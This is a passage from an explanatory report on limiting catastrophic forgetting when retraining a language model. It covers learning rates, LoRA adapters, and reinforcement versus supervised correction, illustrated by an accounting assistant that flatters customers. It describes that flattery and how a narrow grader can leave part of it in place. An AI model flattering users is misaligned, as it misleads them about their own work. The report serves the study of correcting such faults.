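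Rofin and colleagues also link forgetting to *sharpness*, how steeply the loss curves around the model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a sharper point, where later training causes more forgetting. Besides full capacity, this is a second possible explanation for Marek and colleagues' finding that heavily pretrained models are harder to change without forgetting.

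Lin and colleagues derived a limit on the damage for a given amount of new learning:

loss of general ability ≤ *k*₁ × gain + *k*₂ × gain² × step size

Smaller training steps shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the model has to learn, especially how many improbable tokens the new data contains, so no learning rate can guarantee zero forgetting.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

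A small rate is less attractive when the model has a lot to learn. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that, for small steps, the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Examples that surprise the model produce large gradients and do the most harm. Their schedule, called FINCH, therefore sets

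learning rate = base rate ÷ √(recent average loss)

up to a maximum of 0.00005. At a loss of 4 the rate is half the base rate, and at 0.25 it is twice the base rate. The model starts slowly and speeds up as the new material becomes familiar.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three tasks: following instructions in Galician, answering university chemistry questions and learning facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows the results for the last task. Accuracy is in percent, and the general change is the average change, in points, on four tests of common sense, knowledge and following instructions.

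| Training | Qwen, new facts | Qwen, general change | Llama, new facts | Llama, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small constant rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Equal springs | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Summed over all six combinations of model and task, general performance fell by 61.9 points with ordinary training and by 3.9 with FINCH. Qwen's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13.9 points after ordinary training on the invented authors and by 2.6 with FINCH. The model's stated confidence became less reliable with both methods, but the decline was smaller with FINCH.

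The small constant rate worked well for MedCalc but lowered Qwen's score on the invented authors by about 18 points. This is probably because the models could already easily predict most of the words in the MedCalc solutions, but had no way to guess an invented author's birthplace. Candor probably resembles MedCalc in this respect, since the accounting assistant can already find the missing rent when a customer asks it to. If so, the firm could start with a low constant rate and might not need anything more elaborate.

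### How much reported forgetting comes from careless settings?

In some experiments, adjusting the learning rate and the *batch size*, the number of examples per step, prevented most of the forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) varied both while repeating earlier studies that had found severe forgetting after supervised fine-tuning. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools, one setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best setting for that task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. In a similar comparison, Llama-3.1-8B learned more with a gentler setting than with the original one and forgot essentially nothing.

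Researchers often pick the training settings that score highest on the new task. Joshi and colleagues compared this practice with picking the settings that had the best sum of the gain on the new task and the average change in old abilities across nine categories. On chemistry questions, the usual practice gained 2.2 more points on the new task but lost 8.5 points of old ability instead of 1.4, so about five-sixths of the forgetting came from the choice of settings. Neither the new-task score, the training loss, nor the distance the weights had moved separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. The result for distance may explain why penalizing all weight changes equally, which limits that distance, did so little in the other experiments.

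Questions from the American bar exam were an exception. The best setting gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of old ability. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3 points. They saw the same overall pattern in a model with 14 billion weights.

A learning rate that is too high can even damage the new skill. *GAIN* (2026) reports that training a low-rank adapter on Mistral-7B at a learning rate of 0.0003 raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 51.3% to 55.9%, while a rate of 0.001 lowered it to 28.6%.

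These results make it more likely that a lower learning rate would have reduced the safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured. They used a rate 50 times the lower rate in the MedCalc experiment, though the right rate varies with the model and the data.

Careful tuning also takes less work than it seems to. Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A search that halved the range of learning rates each time needed 4 training runs instead of 21, and matched the full search on two tasks out of three. But all nine categories were in English, so a firm that tuned this way could still miss a loss in other languages, like the one Thede and colleagues found.

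### Why an anchor also resists the correction

In all these experiments, the old behavior was worth keeping. Suppose instead that the two-weight model's old answer to (1, 1), which was 2, is wrong and should be 4. The full-matrix penalty solved the earlier problem perfectly, but with λ = 1 it now stops at 3, halfway between the wrong answer and the right one. Projection does worse if the faulty example is in the memory. One step of size 0.1 moves the answer to 2.4. After that, the old and new gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projection removes the whole update and the answer stays at 2.4.

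The same would happen to the accounting assistant if the firm estimated Fisher information from old conversations in which the assistant flatters customers. The weights that produce flattery would count as important, so the penalty would strongly discourage changing them.

The firm can avoid some of this by choosing which data it uses to estimate each weight's importance. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* used separate general material, but the firm could use only examples from its keep list, such as bookkeeping questions. In the two-weight model, suppose the kept skill is answering 1 to the input (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects that answer, so only *w*₁ gets a spring. Training on the corrected example then ends with the weights at (1, 3), where the faulty answer has become 4 and the kept answer is still 1.

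This works because *w*₂ affects the fault and not the kept skill. But flattery and warranted encouragement probably share many weights, so a penalty that protects the encouragement would also preserve the flattery.

A small learning rate adds nothing to the loss that favors the old answers, so it doesn't oppose the correction in this way. But Rofin and colleagues found that it keeps the model's internal representations closer to the original, and the representations it preserves may include those behind the flattery.

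## Do low-rank adapters protect the rest of the model?

Penalties and small learning rates limit how far the old weights move, whereas a *low-rank adapter* freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. The standard method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), dates from 2021 and is now a common way to fine-tune language models, mainly because it needs far less memory than training all the weights. Models trained this way still forget, even though their old weights are frozen, and sometimes they forget more than models whose weights all changed.

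### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix *W* turns one list of numbers *x*, part of the model's internal representation of the text, into another list, *Wx*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = *Wx* + scale × *BAx*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has *rank* 16. Then *A* condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and *B* expands those 16 into 4,096 adjustments to the output. Together *A* and *B* have 131,072 weights, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

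A low-rank adapter can change the model's behavior on old tasks even though the original weights are frozen, because it adjusts outputs for every prompt. In the two-weight model, *W* is (1, 1), and the model must learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0) while still answering 2 to (1, 1). If *A* is fixed at (1, 0.5) and only *B*, here a single number, is trained, *B* rises to 2. With a scale of 1, the effective weights are then (3, 2). The model answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 5, which is worse than the 4 that ordinary training produced. If *A* had been (1, −1), the effective weights would have been (3, −1), which solve both tasks. Both adapters fit the new example perfectly, so nothing in the new data favors the harmless one.

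### Learning less and forgetting less

The usual view of adapters comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama-2-7B. The table shows results after training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical text. New skill is the percentage score on programming or school mathematics problems, and old abilities is the average percentage score on three tests of common sense and school science.

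| Training text | What was trained | New skill | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | All weights | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Code | Adapter, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | All weights | 29.3 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics | Adapter, rank 256 | 20.3 | 61.6 |

The adapter learned less than full training on code and also forgot less, but on mathematics it learned much less and forgot almost as much. Corrective retraining more closely resembles a separate experiment that used programming questions and answers. In that experiment, a rank-256 adapter matched full training on the new skill (49.8% against 49.7%) and forgot less, while adapters with the more common ranks of 16 and 64 learned less.

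*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a larger difference. Pandey trained BERT, a small text-classification model, on four language tasks in sequence. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks, and LoRA lost 0.6. Yet the fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. These figures imply that accuracy right after learning each task averaged about 79% with full fine-tuning and about 60% with LoRA, so LoRA had less accuracy to lose. Elastic weight consolidation, the method that ties important weights to their old values, lost 15.5 points but finished at 67.0%, ahead of both, though Pandey ran it with different random seeds.

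Pandey also froze varying shares of BERT's weights without using an adapter. Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of them were frozen, and training only the output classifier protected old tasks about as well as LoRA did. In this experiment, the protection seems to have come from training very little of the model rather than from low rank itself.

### The learning rate decides many comparisons

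Adapters need different settings from full fine-tuning, and a comparison that ignores this can be biased toward either method. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. Adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction or reasoning datasets, and even a rank of 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Adapters fell behind when the data exceeded what they could store. Their best learning rate was about ten times higher than that of full fine-tuning. They also did much worse when attached only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and not to the feed-forward layers.

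Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods and attached the adapters only to attention layers, so LoRA's low accuracy in that study may be poor evidence of what a well-configured adapter can learn. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a better learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points on a task of recognizing unsafe prompts, and the two methods then performed about equally, at 84.5% and 84.1%.

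*LoRA Without Regret* measured only learning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tuned the learning rate for both learning and forgetting. They trained GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and saved checkpoints during training. For every LoRA checkpoint, a fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned the most, as Biderman and colleagues had done, LoRA again learned less and forgot less. Lowering the learning rate can therefore reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning too.

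This advantage depended on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In GPT-2, the best trade-off came from fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining. A firm that adapts somebody else's model may not know which optimizer that was.

Results from models with 14 billion weights or more are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics that updated all the weights cut Qwen3-14B's score on competition problems from 45.8% to 22.2%. Runs that trained adapters on models with 14 and 32 billion weights showed no such loss.

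*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-14B, which forgot more when trained with an adapter than when all its weights were trained. The model learned Brazil's official clinical guidelines from a large set of rewritten versions. With all its weights trained, it answered 86.3% of the questions about the guidelines correctly and lost an average of 4.7 points on five other tests. With an adapter, it answered 77.1% correctly and lost an average of 7.7 points. Both versions lost the most on following instructions. Marek and colleagues likewise found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in their mathematics experiment.

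One difference between these cases is how much the model had to learn. Clinical guidelines contain thousands of dosages and criteria that the model cannot infer, which may exceed an adapter's capacity. Rewarding right answers in mathematics mostly sharpens skills the model already has. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) describes another case where adapters were too small. In three customer-service domains, full fine-tuning taught multi-step procedures better than LoRA at every rank tried. For the travel domain, even the best possible rank-128 adapter could have reproduced only 42.5% of the full weight change, measured by its squared size. Training for candor should be closer to the mathematics case, which favors an adapter, though none of these studies tried to correct flattery.

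### New directions in the weights

An adapter can damage old skills even when it learns the new task well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause in the weight matrices. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength that sets how much it contributes to the output. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new directions, called *intruder dimensions*, that resembled none of the old ones.

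The researchers tested whether these directions cause forgetting by weakening them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, they reduced the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their single-task comparisons, but at high learning rates it added many intruder directions and forgot more.

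The firm could apply the same repair after correcting its assistant, since it needs only the old and new weights to find the intruders. It would then have to check that the flattery had not returned, because the experiment weakened directions that mattered little for a mathematics test, and the firm's correction may depend more on the directions it weakens.

### Rank, and a penalty for the adapter

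An adapter's rank seems to control the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, and *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simplified network. In that network, increasing the rank beyond the number of features the new task requires added forgetting but little learning.

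In practice, changing the rank has unreliable effects. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two assistants with 7 and 8 billion weights at five ranks from 8 to 128, and no rank was best everywhere. On general knowledge, the choice of rank changed the accuracy of Llama, one of the two assistants, by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Training on school mathematics made Llama worse at that subject with every method. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.1% at the best rank, 65.4% at the worst, and 56.3% with full fine-tuning. Rathore and colleagues appear to have used one learning rate throughout, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning.

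The effect also varied by subject. After Llama was trained on medical questions with an adapter, its accuracy on legal questions rose from 34.3% to 58.2%, but its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 31.2% to 21.0%.

Rank may be a poor guide to forgetting because adapters don't use their full rank. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured how evenly an adapter spreads its changes over the available directions. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, a rank-896 adapter acted like one of about rank 361. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that ranks from 1 to 32 led to nearly identical forgetting when the tasks were different enough, because the gradients used about one direction at any rank.

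Sawada and Goyal added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the adapter's changes evenly across directions. They measured forgetting by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower for better predictions. The new term lowered the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text from 19.6 to 14.7, and the model learned its new material slightly better. Fully training the same layers gave a perplexity of 16.6 but better preserved the model's predictions of code and mathematics. With or without the extra term, almost all of the adapter's changes lay along directions that were new to the model. New directions may therefore cause the most forgetting when a few of them dominate.

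A penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation is easier to apply to an adapter than to the full model, because an adapter has far fewer weights to rate for importance. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, 2025) used a single batch from each of three public datasets to estimate which adapter weights affect old abilities, then penalized changes to those weights while teaching Llama-3.2-3B school mathematics.

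| Training | Old abilities | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal penalty on every adapter weight | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Penalty by importance | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The importance ratings protected old abilities nearly as well as the equal penalty did, without hindering learning as that penalty had. The tests of old abilities used the same three datasets as the ratings, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but ratings based on just one dataset could also protect performance on the other two. As with elastic weight consolidation, the accounting firm would have to base its ratings on the keep list.

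### What a detachable correction offers

The clearest benefit of an adapter to a principal is that it leaves the old model intact. If the candor adapter makes the assistant cold, the firm can switch it off and get exactly the previous assistant back. Full fine-tuning allows this only if the firm stored a complete copy of the old weights. Adapters are small enough that the firm can keep every version. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million weights in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million, or 0.6% of the model. One server can also hold many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request.

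The firm could therefore apply the candor adapter only to requests for an opinion and answer everything else with the frozen model, so its behavior on those other requests would not change at all. No penalty can provide this protection. But sorting the requests is difficult. A customer may ask for a tax calculation and an opinion in the same message, and an assistant that flatters in its opinions may also agree too readily when a customer misstates a tax rule.

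### Combining adapters

Adapters that work separately can fail when they are used together. Suppose the two-weight model needs one correction so that it answers 3 to the input (1, 0), and another so that it answers 3 to (1, 1). Trained separately from the weights (1, 1), one adapter adds (2, 0) and the other adds (0.5, 0.5), and each gives the right answer on its own input. Used together, they give weights of (3.5, 1.5), so the model answers 3.5 to (1, 0) and 5 to (1, 1). This happens because each adapter was trained without the other, so neither was adjusted for the other's effect.

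Training the adapters one after another avoids this blind addition but causes another problem. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on six tasks in sequence, adding each finished adapter to the weights before training the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the initial task, but after that, performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA, especially at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. They conclude that keeping adapters separate is safer. That suits a firm with different adapters for different customers better than one that needs several corrections in every answer.

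### Who can remove the correction?

Because the adapter can be detached, the firm can undo a mistaken correction, but others can also undo a good one. If the assistant runs on the firm's servers, only the firm and anyone who breaks in can detach the adapter, though the flattery would also return if a server accidentally loaded the model without it. If the assistant runs on customers' computers, the adapter is a separate file, and a customer who prefers praise can delete it without retraining the model.

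The firm can prevent this by adding *BA* to *W* and shipping only the sum. It then can't easily swap adapters on those machines, and a customer who has the old weights can still go back to them. If the firm built its assistant on a model with public weights, and that model already flattered users, anyone can go back to the old weights.

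## Does it matter whether the correction is taught by examples or by reinforcement?

In most experiments, models that learned a new task by reinforcement kept more of their old skills than models that learned it by copying examples. Reinforcement works on replies the model already gives, so it can often teach the task with a smaller change in behavior. For the same reason, it works poorly for teaching a behavior the model almost never shows.

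### Two objectives for one correction

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−average of ln π(*y*), over replies *y* that somebody else wrote

where π(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the reply. Reinforcement learning minimizes

−average of *A*(*y*) × ln π(*y*), over replies *y* that the model has just written

*A*(*y*) is the *advantage*, which compares the reply's reward with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so only replies with above-average rewards become more probable. Training on outputs the model has just produced is called *on-policy* training.

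Suppose a customer asks the accounting assistant for its opinion on a budget that leaves out rent, and a grader gives full marks to any reply that mentions the missing rent. The table shows the assistant's old replies and two ways of earning full marks every time.

| Reply | Old model | Closest corrected model | Model trained only on formal warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 30% | 0% | 0% |
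| Plain mention of the rent | 49% | 70% | 0% |
| Question about the rent | 20% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Formal risk warning | 1% | 1.4% | 100% |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0 | 0.36 nats | 4.6 nats |

The corrected model closest to the original drops the flattery and scales up the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The other model is just as candid, but it no longer expresses that candor in the assistant's usual ways, because the firm's writers happened to prefer formal warnings.

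In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that this proportional rescaling is the smallest change, measured from the new model to the old one, that earns full reward. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the successful model closest to the old one, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks do not fully meet. Supervised training instead moves the model toward its examples, even if they are far from what the old model would produce.

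### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen 2.5 3B, an assistant with 3 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with the same prompts for supervised training and reinforcement learning. The supervised examples for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, and the reinforcement runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of copies with different settings and plotted each copy's score on the new task against its score on six general tests. For each method, they drew a curve through the best trade-offs.

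As the new skill improved, performance on the old tests stayed almost flat with reinforcement but fell with supervised training. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses elsewhere. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can and the researchers tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off as the smaller model after supervised training on the chemistry questions.

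Some of the gap may come from the learning rates used. The lowest rate in the supervised language-model runs was 0.00001, ten times the rate that preserved general ability in Lin and colleagues' MedCalc experiment.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A network first learned to recognize clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It gave the even-or-odd answer by naming any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One supervised version of this training labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the reinforcement version rewarded any correct answer.

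Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured only on the new task. Training by examples and training by reinforcement fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, and changes in internal activity explained at most 55%. Across the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. They call this relationship an empirical forgetting law. They don't know why a large change on the new task disrupts old skills, and they have not tested the law on the largest models.

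If the law is right, supervised training on a well-chosen dataset should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the old network's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement did. They did not construct such a dataset for a language model, where calculating it would be much harder.

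Another experiment separated two features of reinforcement learning, sampling the model's own replies and making bad ones less likely. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that made wrong answers less likely, but took all its answers from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. Sampling the model's own replies therefore seems to be what protects old skills. This may also help explain why safety training reduced reasoning ability less when Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the refusals in its own words.

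### Where the law may fail

The law uses the new task to predict what happens to old ones. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) gives a firmer guarantee, but it needs the divergence on the old prompts themselves:

change in average score ≤ average of √(2 × KL divergence from new to old)

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a divergence of 0.02 nats on bookkeeping questions means the score can fall by at most 0.2. The bound is loose, and the firm could calculate it only for skills it had thought to put on its keep list.

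Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that divergence on the new task indicates forgetting only when the old and new tasks are close. They also suspect that earlier tests understated forgetting because the models had probably seen the test material in pretraining. So they trained a 4-billion-weight model that reads images and text on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, visual mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO, and the last row is Luo and colleagues' own method.

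| Training | Each task right after learning it | All five tasks at the end | Eleven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| GSPO with protected weights | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

The untrained model scored 59.5% on the eleven other tests. GRPO lost 10.9 points on the five tasks and supervised training lost 22.5, so reinforcement still caused less forgetting, but its losses were substantial.

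The protected-weights method resembles elastic weight consolidation. After each task, it marks the weights that moved the most and penalizes further changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead barely helped. Like elastic weight consolidation, it could also protect the flattery, especially if the model learned it during the last round of training.

The link between divergence and forgetting also holds for dispositions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models on school mathematics with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower it scored on safety and helpfulness, although larger models lost less.

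### A better-informed copy as the teacher

A single reward gives little information about which part of a long reply was good. *Self-distillation* gives a more detailed signal. The model answers a prompt, while a copy, the teacher, gets the same prompt with extra help, such as a correct solution. At every token of the model's reply, training moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's. For the accounting firm, the extra help could be a note that the budget leaves out the rent. The model still trains on its own replies, so one might expect it to keep its old skills as well as it does under reinforcement.

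Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. They trained it on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then coding. The table shows, in percent, its accuracy on competition mathematics and its average score on ten tests after each stage.

| Last stage completed | Mathematics, self-distillation | Mathematics, GRPO | All tests, self-distillation | All tests, GRPO |
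|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 56.4 | 44.7 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Science | 49.3 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Tool use | 41.1 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| Coding | 34.4 | 57.3 | 52.6 | 69.9 |

Self-distillation taught mathematics faster than GRPO, but three more rounds of training erased nearly all of the gain. With GRPO, the model's mathematics score kept rising even while it trained on other subjects. Self-distillation also failed to teach tool use in this sequence. The model's tool-use score was 48.9% before any training, 37.4% right after training on tool use, and 9.9% at the end. Its coding score rose from 56.4% to 61.8% in the last stage, which trained it on coding.

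In one variant, the teacher mixed in 5% of the student's weights at every step, and the model's scores fell to almost zero on every test during the tool-use stage. The model repeatedly printed the command for drawing a box around a final answer. This command was common in its replies because the mathematics and science prompts had asked for boxed answers. The teacher, a recent copy of the student, assigned the command a high probability, and training then made it even more probable. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only once every ten steps raised this variant's competition score from 34.4% to 55.0%.

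Some of the difference in forgetting between self-distillation and GRPO may come from their learning rates. Wang and colleagues ran self-distillation at 0.00001 and GRPO at 0.000001, and Rofin and colleagues showed that higher rates cause more forgetting even when the model learns the same amount.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is that self-distillation does not train toward the successful model closest to the old one, because the teacher may favor one way of succeeding. Suppose the extra help for the accounting assistant is a sample reply with a formal risk warning, and the teacher then gives formal warnings 50% of the time, plain mentions 35% and questions 15%. The divergence from the old model is 1.8 nats, five times the minimum of 0.36. Wang and colleagues prove that this excess equals the divergence between the teacher's target and the closest model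 with the same success rate.

Self-distillation has done better when researchers used it once. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B to use tools. Supervised training raised its tool-use score from 34.0% to 60.8% but lowered its average on five general tests from 64.4% to 59.7%. Self-distillation raised tool use to 55.7% and lowered the general average to 61.7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, self-distillation left the general average unchanged at 66.0%, but tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. The researchers suggest that self-distillation suits subjects the model already partly knows, since a teacher's signal is unreliable when the student's own reply is badly wrong.

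In their alternative, the teacher sees an expert's whole reply in its prompt, and the student learns the teacher's probabilities at each point along that reply, so other sensible wordings keep some probability. With this method, Llama scored 67.0% on tool use and 64.8% on the general tests, slightly better than supervised training on both.

### Why tasks at a middle distance suffered most

Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on one subject each, and compared the change in accuracy on each test with how much its questions differed from the training questions. Models trained by self-distillation generally improved on very similar tests and held steady or improved on very different ones, with the clearest losses on tests in between. For example, accuracy on logic puzzles dropped by 7.1 points after mathematics training but rose by 8.2 points after science training, whose questions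 were less like the puzzles.

The proposed explanation is that training shifts the model's way of answering toward the new subject. The shift improves performance on similar tests and barely affects distant ones. A test in the middle is close enough for the shift to change the model's answers, but too different for the change to help. This matches the linear theory of Evron and colleagues. The evidence is weak, however, because four of the six middle-distance cases that Wang and colleagues list involve the same test of graduate-level science, and performance on that test may simply be easy to damage.

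### What examples teach besides the answer

Supervised examples also teach a style, and the style alone can cause errors. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple classifier that can express each of two answers in several ways, just as "4" and "four" are the same answer to 2 + 2. All the training examples are correct, but their writer prefers some expressions to others.

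Suppose the assistant must judge whether a budget is sound, and it answers with the highest-scoring phrase. For one sound budget, every phrase meaning "sound" scores 2 and every phrase meaning "unsound" scores 1. The firm's examples nearly always begin their criticism with the same "unsound" phrase, so training adds 1.5 to that phrase's score on budgets in general. The phrase now scores 2.5, more than any correct phrase, so the assistant calls this budget unsound even though no example called a sound budget unsound.

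Liang and colleagues prove that supervised training can cause such errors when the new prompts have, on average, some feature unrelated to the right answer, and the writer's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. The model is then more likely to misjudge old prompts that share the feature. Reinforcement that rewards only correctness adds no such preference to a model that starts without one. In their simulations, the two methods no longer differed when the writer used all expressions equally often and the training data was effectively unlimited. The errors can also be temporary, since further training with small steps eventually removes them. Their model is far simpler than a language model, but the result fits the damage that identical refusals caused in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

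Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe a more direct effect. Let β be the share of a model's output that comes from an old behavior. If the new examples never show that behavior, the supervised loss contains the term

ln( 1 ÷ (1 − β) )

which is 0.36 at β = 0.3 and zero at β = 0. Training therefore pushes the old behavior toward zero, however well the model performs it. When the old behavior is a skill, this is catastrophic forgetting, but when it is flattery, it is what the firm wants.

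In their analysis, reinforcement learning keeps the old behavior, but they model reinforcement learning as matching a target that already includes some of that behavior. For a related method that optimizes reward more directly, they find that the old behavior can disappear if the penalty keeping the model near its starting point is too weak.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, reach a more favorable conclusion about self-distillation than Wang and colleagues. They treat reasoning as a path through a network of steps, most routine and a few decisive. The teacher gets hints only about the decisive steps, so training changes the model only at those points, whereas supervised training on a complete solution changes every step, including routine ones that other tasks use. Their proof assumes that the pretrained model already reaches the decisive points by varied routes.

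The two results may differ because the teachers were given different information. In their mathematics and science training, Wang and colleagues gave the teacher an entire correct solution, which can change its probabilities at every token. If that explains the difference, the firm should give its teacher a short note about the missing rent instead of an ideal reply.

### When the wanted behavior never appears

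Reinforcement can only strengthen replies the model produces. If the wanted behavior appears once in 1,000 replies, the chance that none of 1,000 samples contains it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples.

Shenfeld and colleagues used groups of 64 replies per prompt. If only 1 in 1,000 replies were good, about 94% of such groups would contain none. Every reply in those groups would earn the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The same limit appears in Liang and colleagues' classifier, where reinforcement moves the model in the same direction as supervised training, but each step is multiplied by the probability that the model already answers correctly. The step is 70% of the supervised size when that probability is 70%, and a thousandth of it when the probability is 1 in 1,000.

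Reinforcement should easily correct the accounting assistant on ordinary requests, because 70% of its replies are already candid. Correction would be harder if the assistant almost always gave in to customers who insisted on a wrong tax rule.

More entrenched faults also take a larger change to remove. The smallest possible change is −ln of the share of replies that are already good, which is 0.36 nats when 70% are good and 6.9 nats when 1 in 1,000 is. If the forgetting law holds for corrections, removing an entrenched fault will therefore damage old skills more, even when the change is as small as possible.

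The firm can make rare behavior appear in several ways. It can train on a few written examples before starting reinforcement, or give partial credit, as Luo and colleagues did by rewarding each correct step in a navigation task. It can also tell the assistant to be blunt, keep the good replies, and train the assistant to give them without the instruction. Because the assistant would have written those replies itself, they should stay fairly close to its usual style, though none of these experiments tried this on flattery.

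### The smallest change may be too small

Preferring the smallest change preserves skills, but it also preserves any part of the fault that the grader does not check for. Suppose that, out of 100 old replies, 30 lavishly praise the budget without mentioning the rent, 28 do both, and 42 mention the rent without lavish praise. A grader that checks only for the rent gives full marks to the last two groups. The successful model closest to the old one keeps those groups in the same proportion, so 40% of its replies are still lavish, down from 58%. Supervised examples without lavish praise would push that share toward zero.

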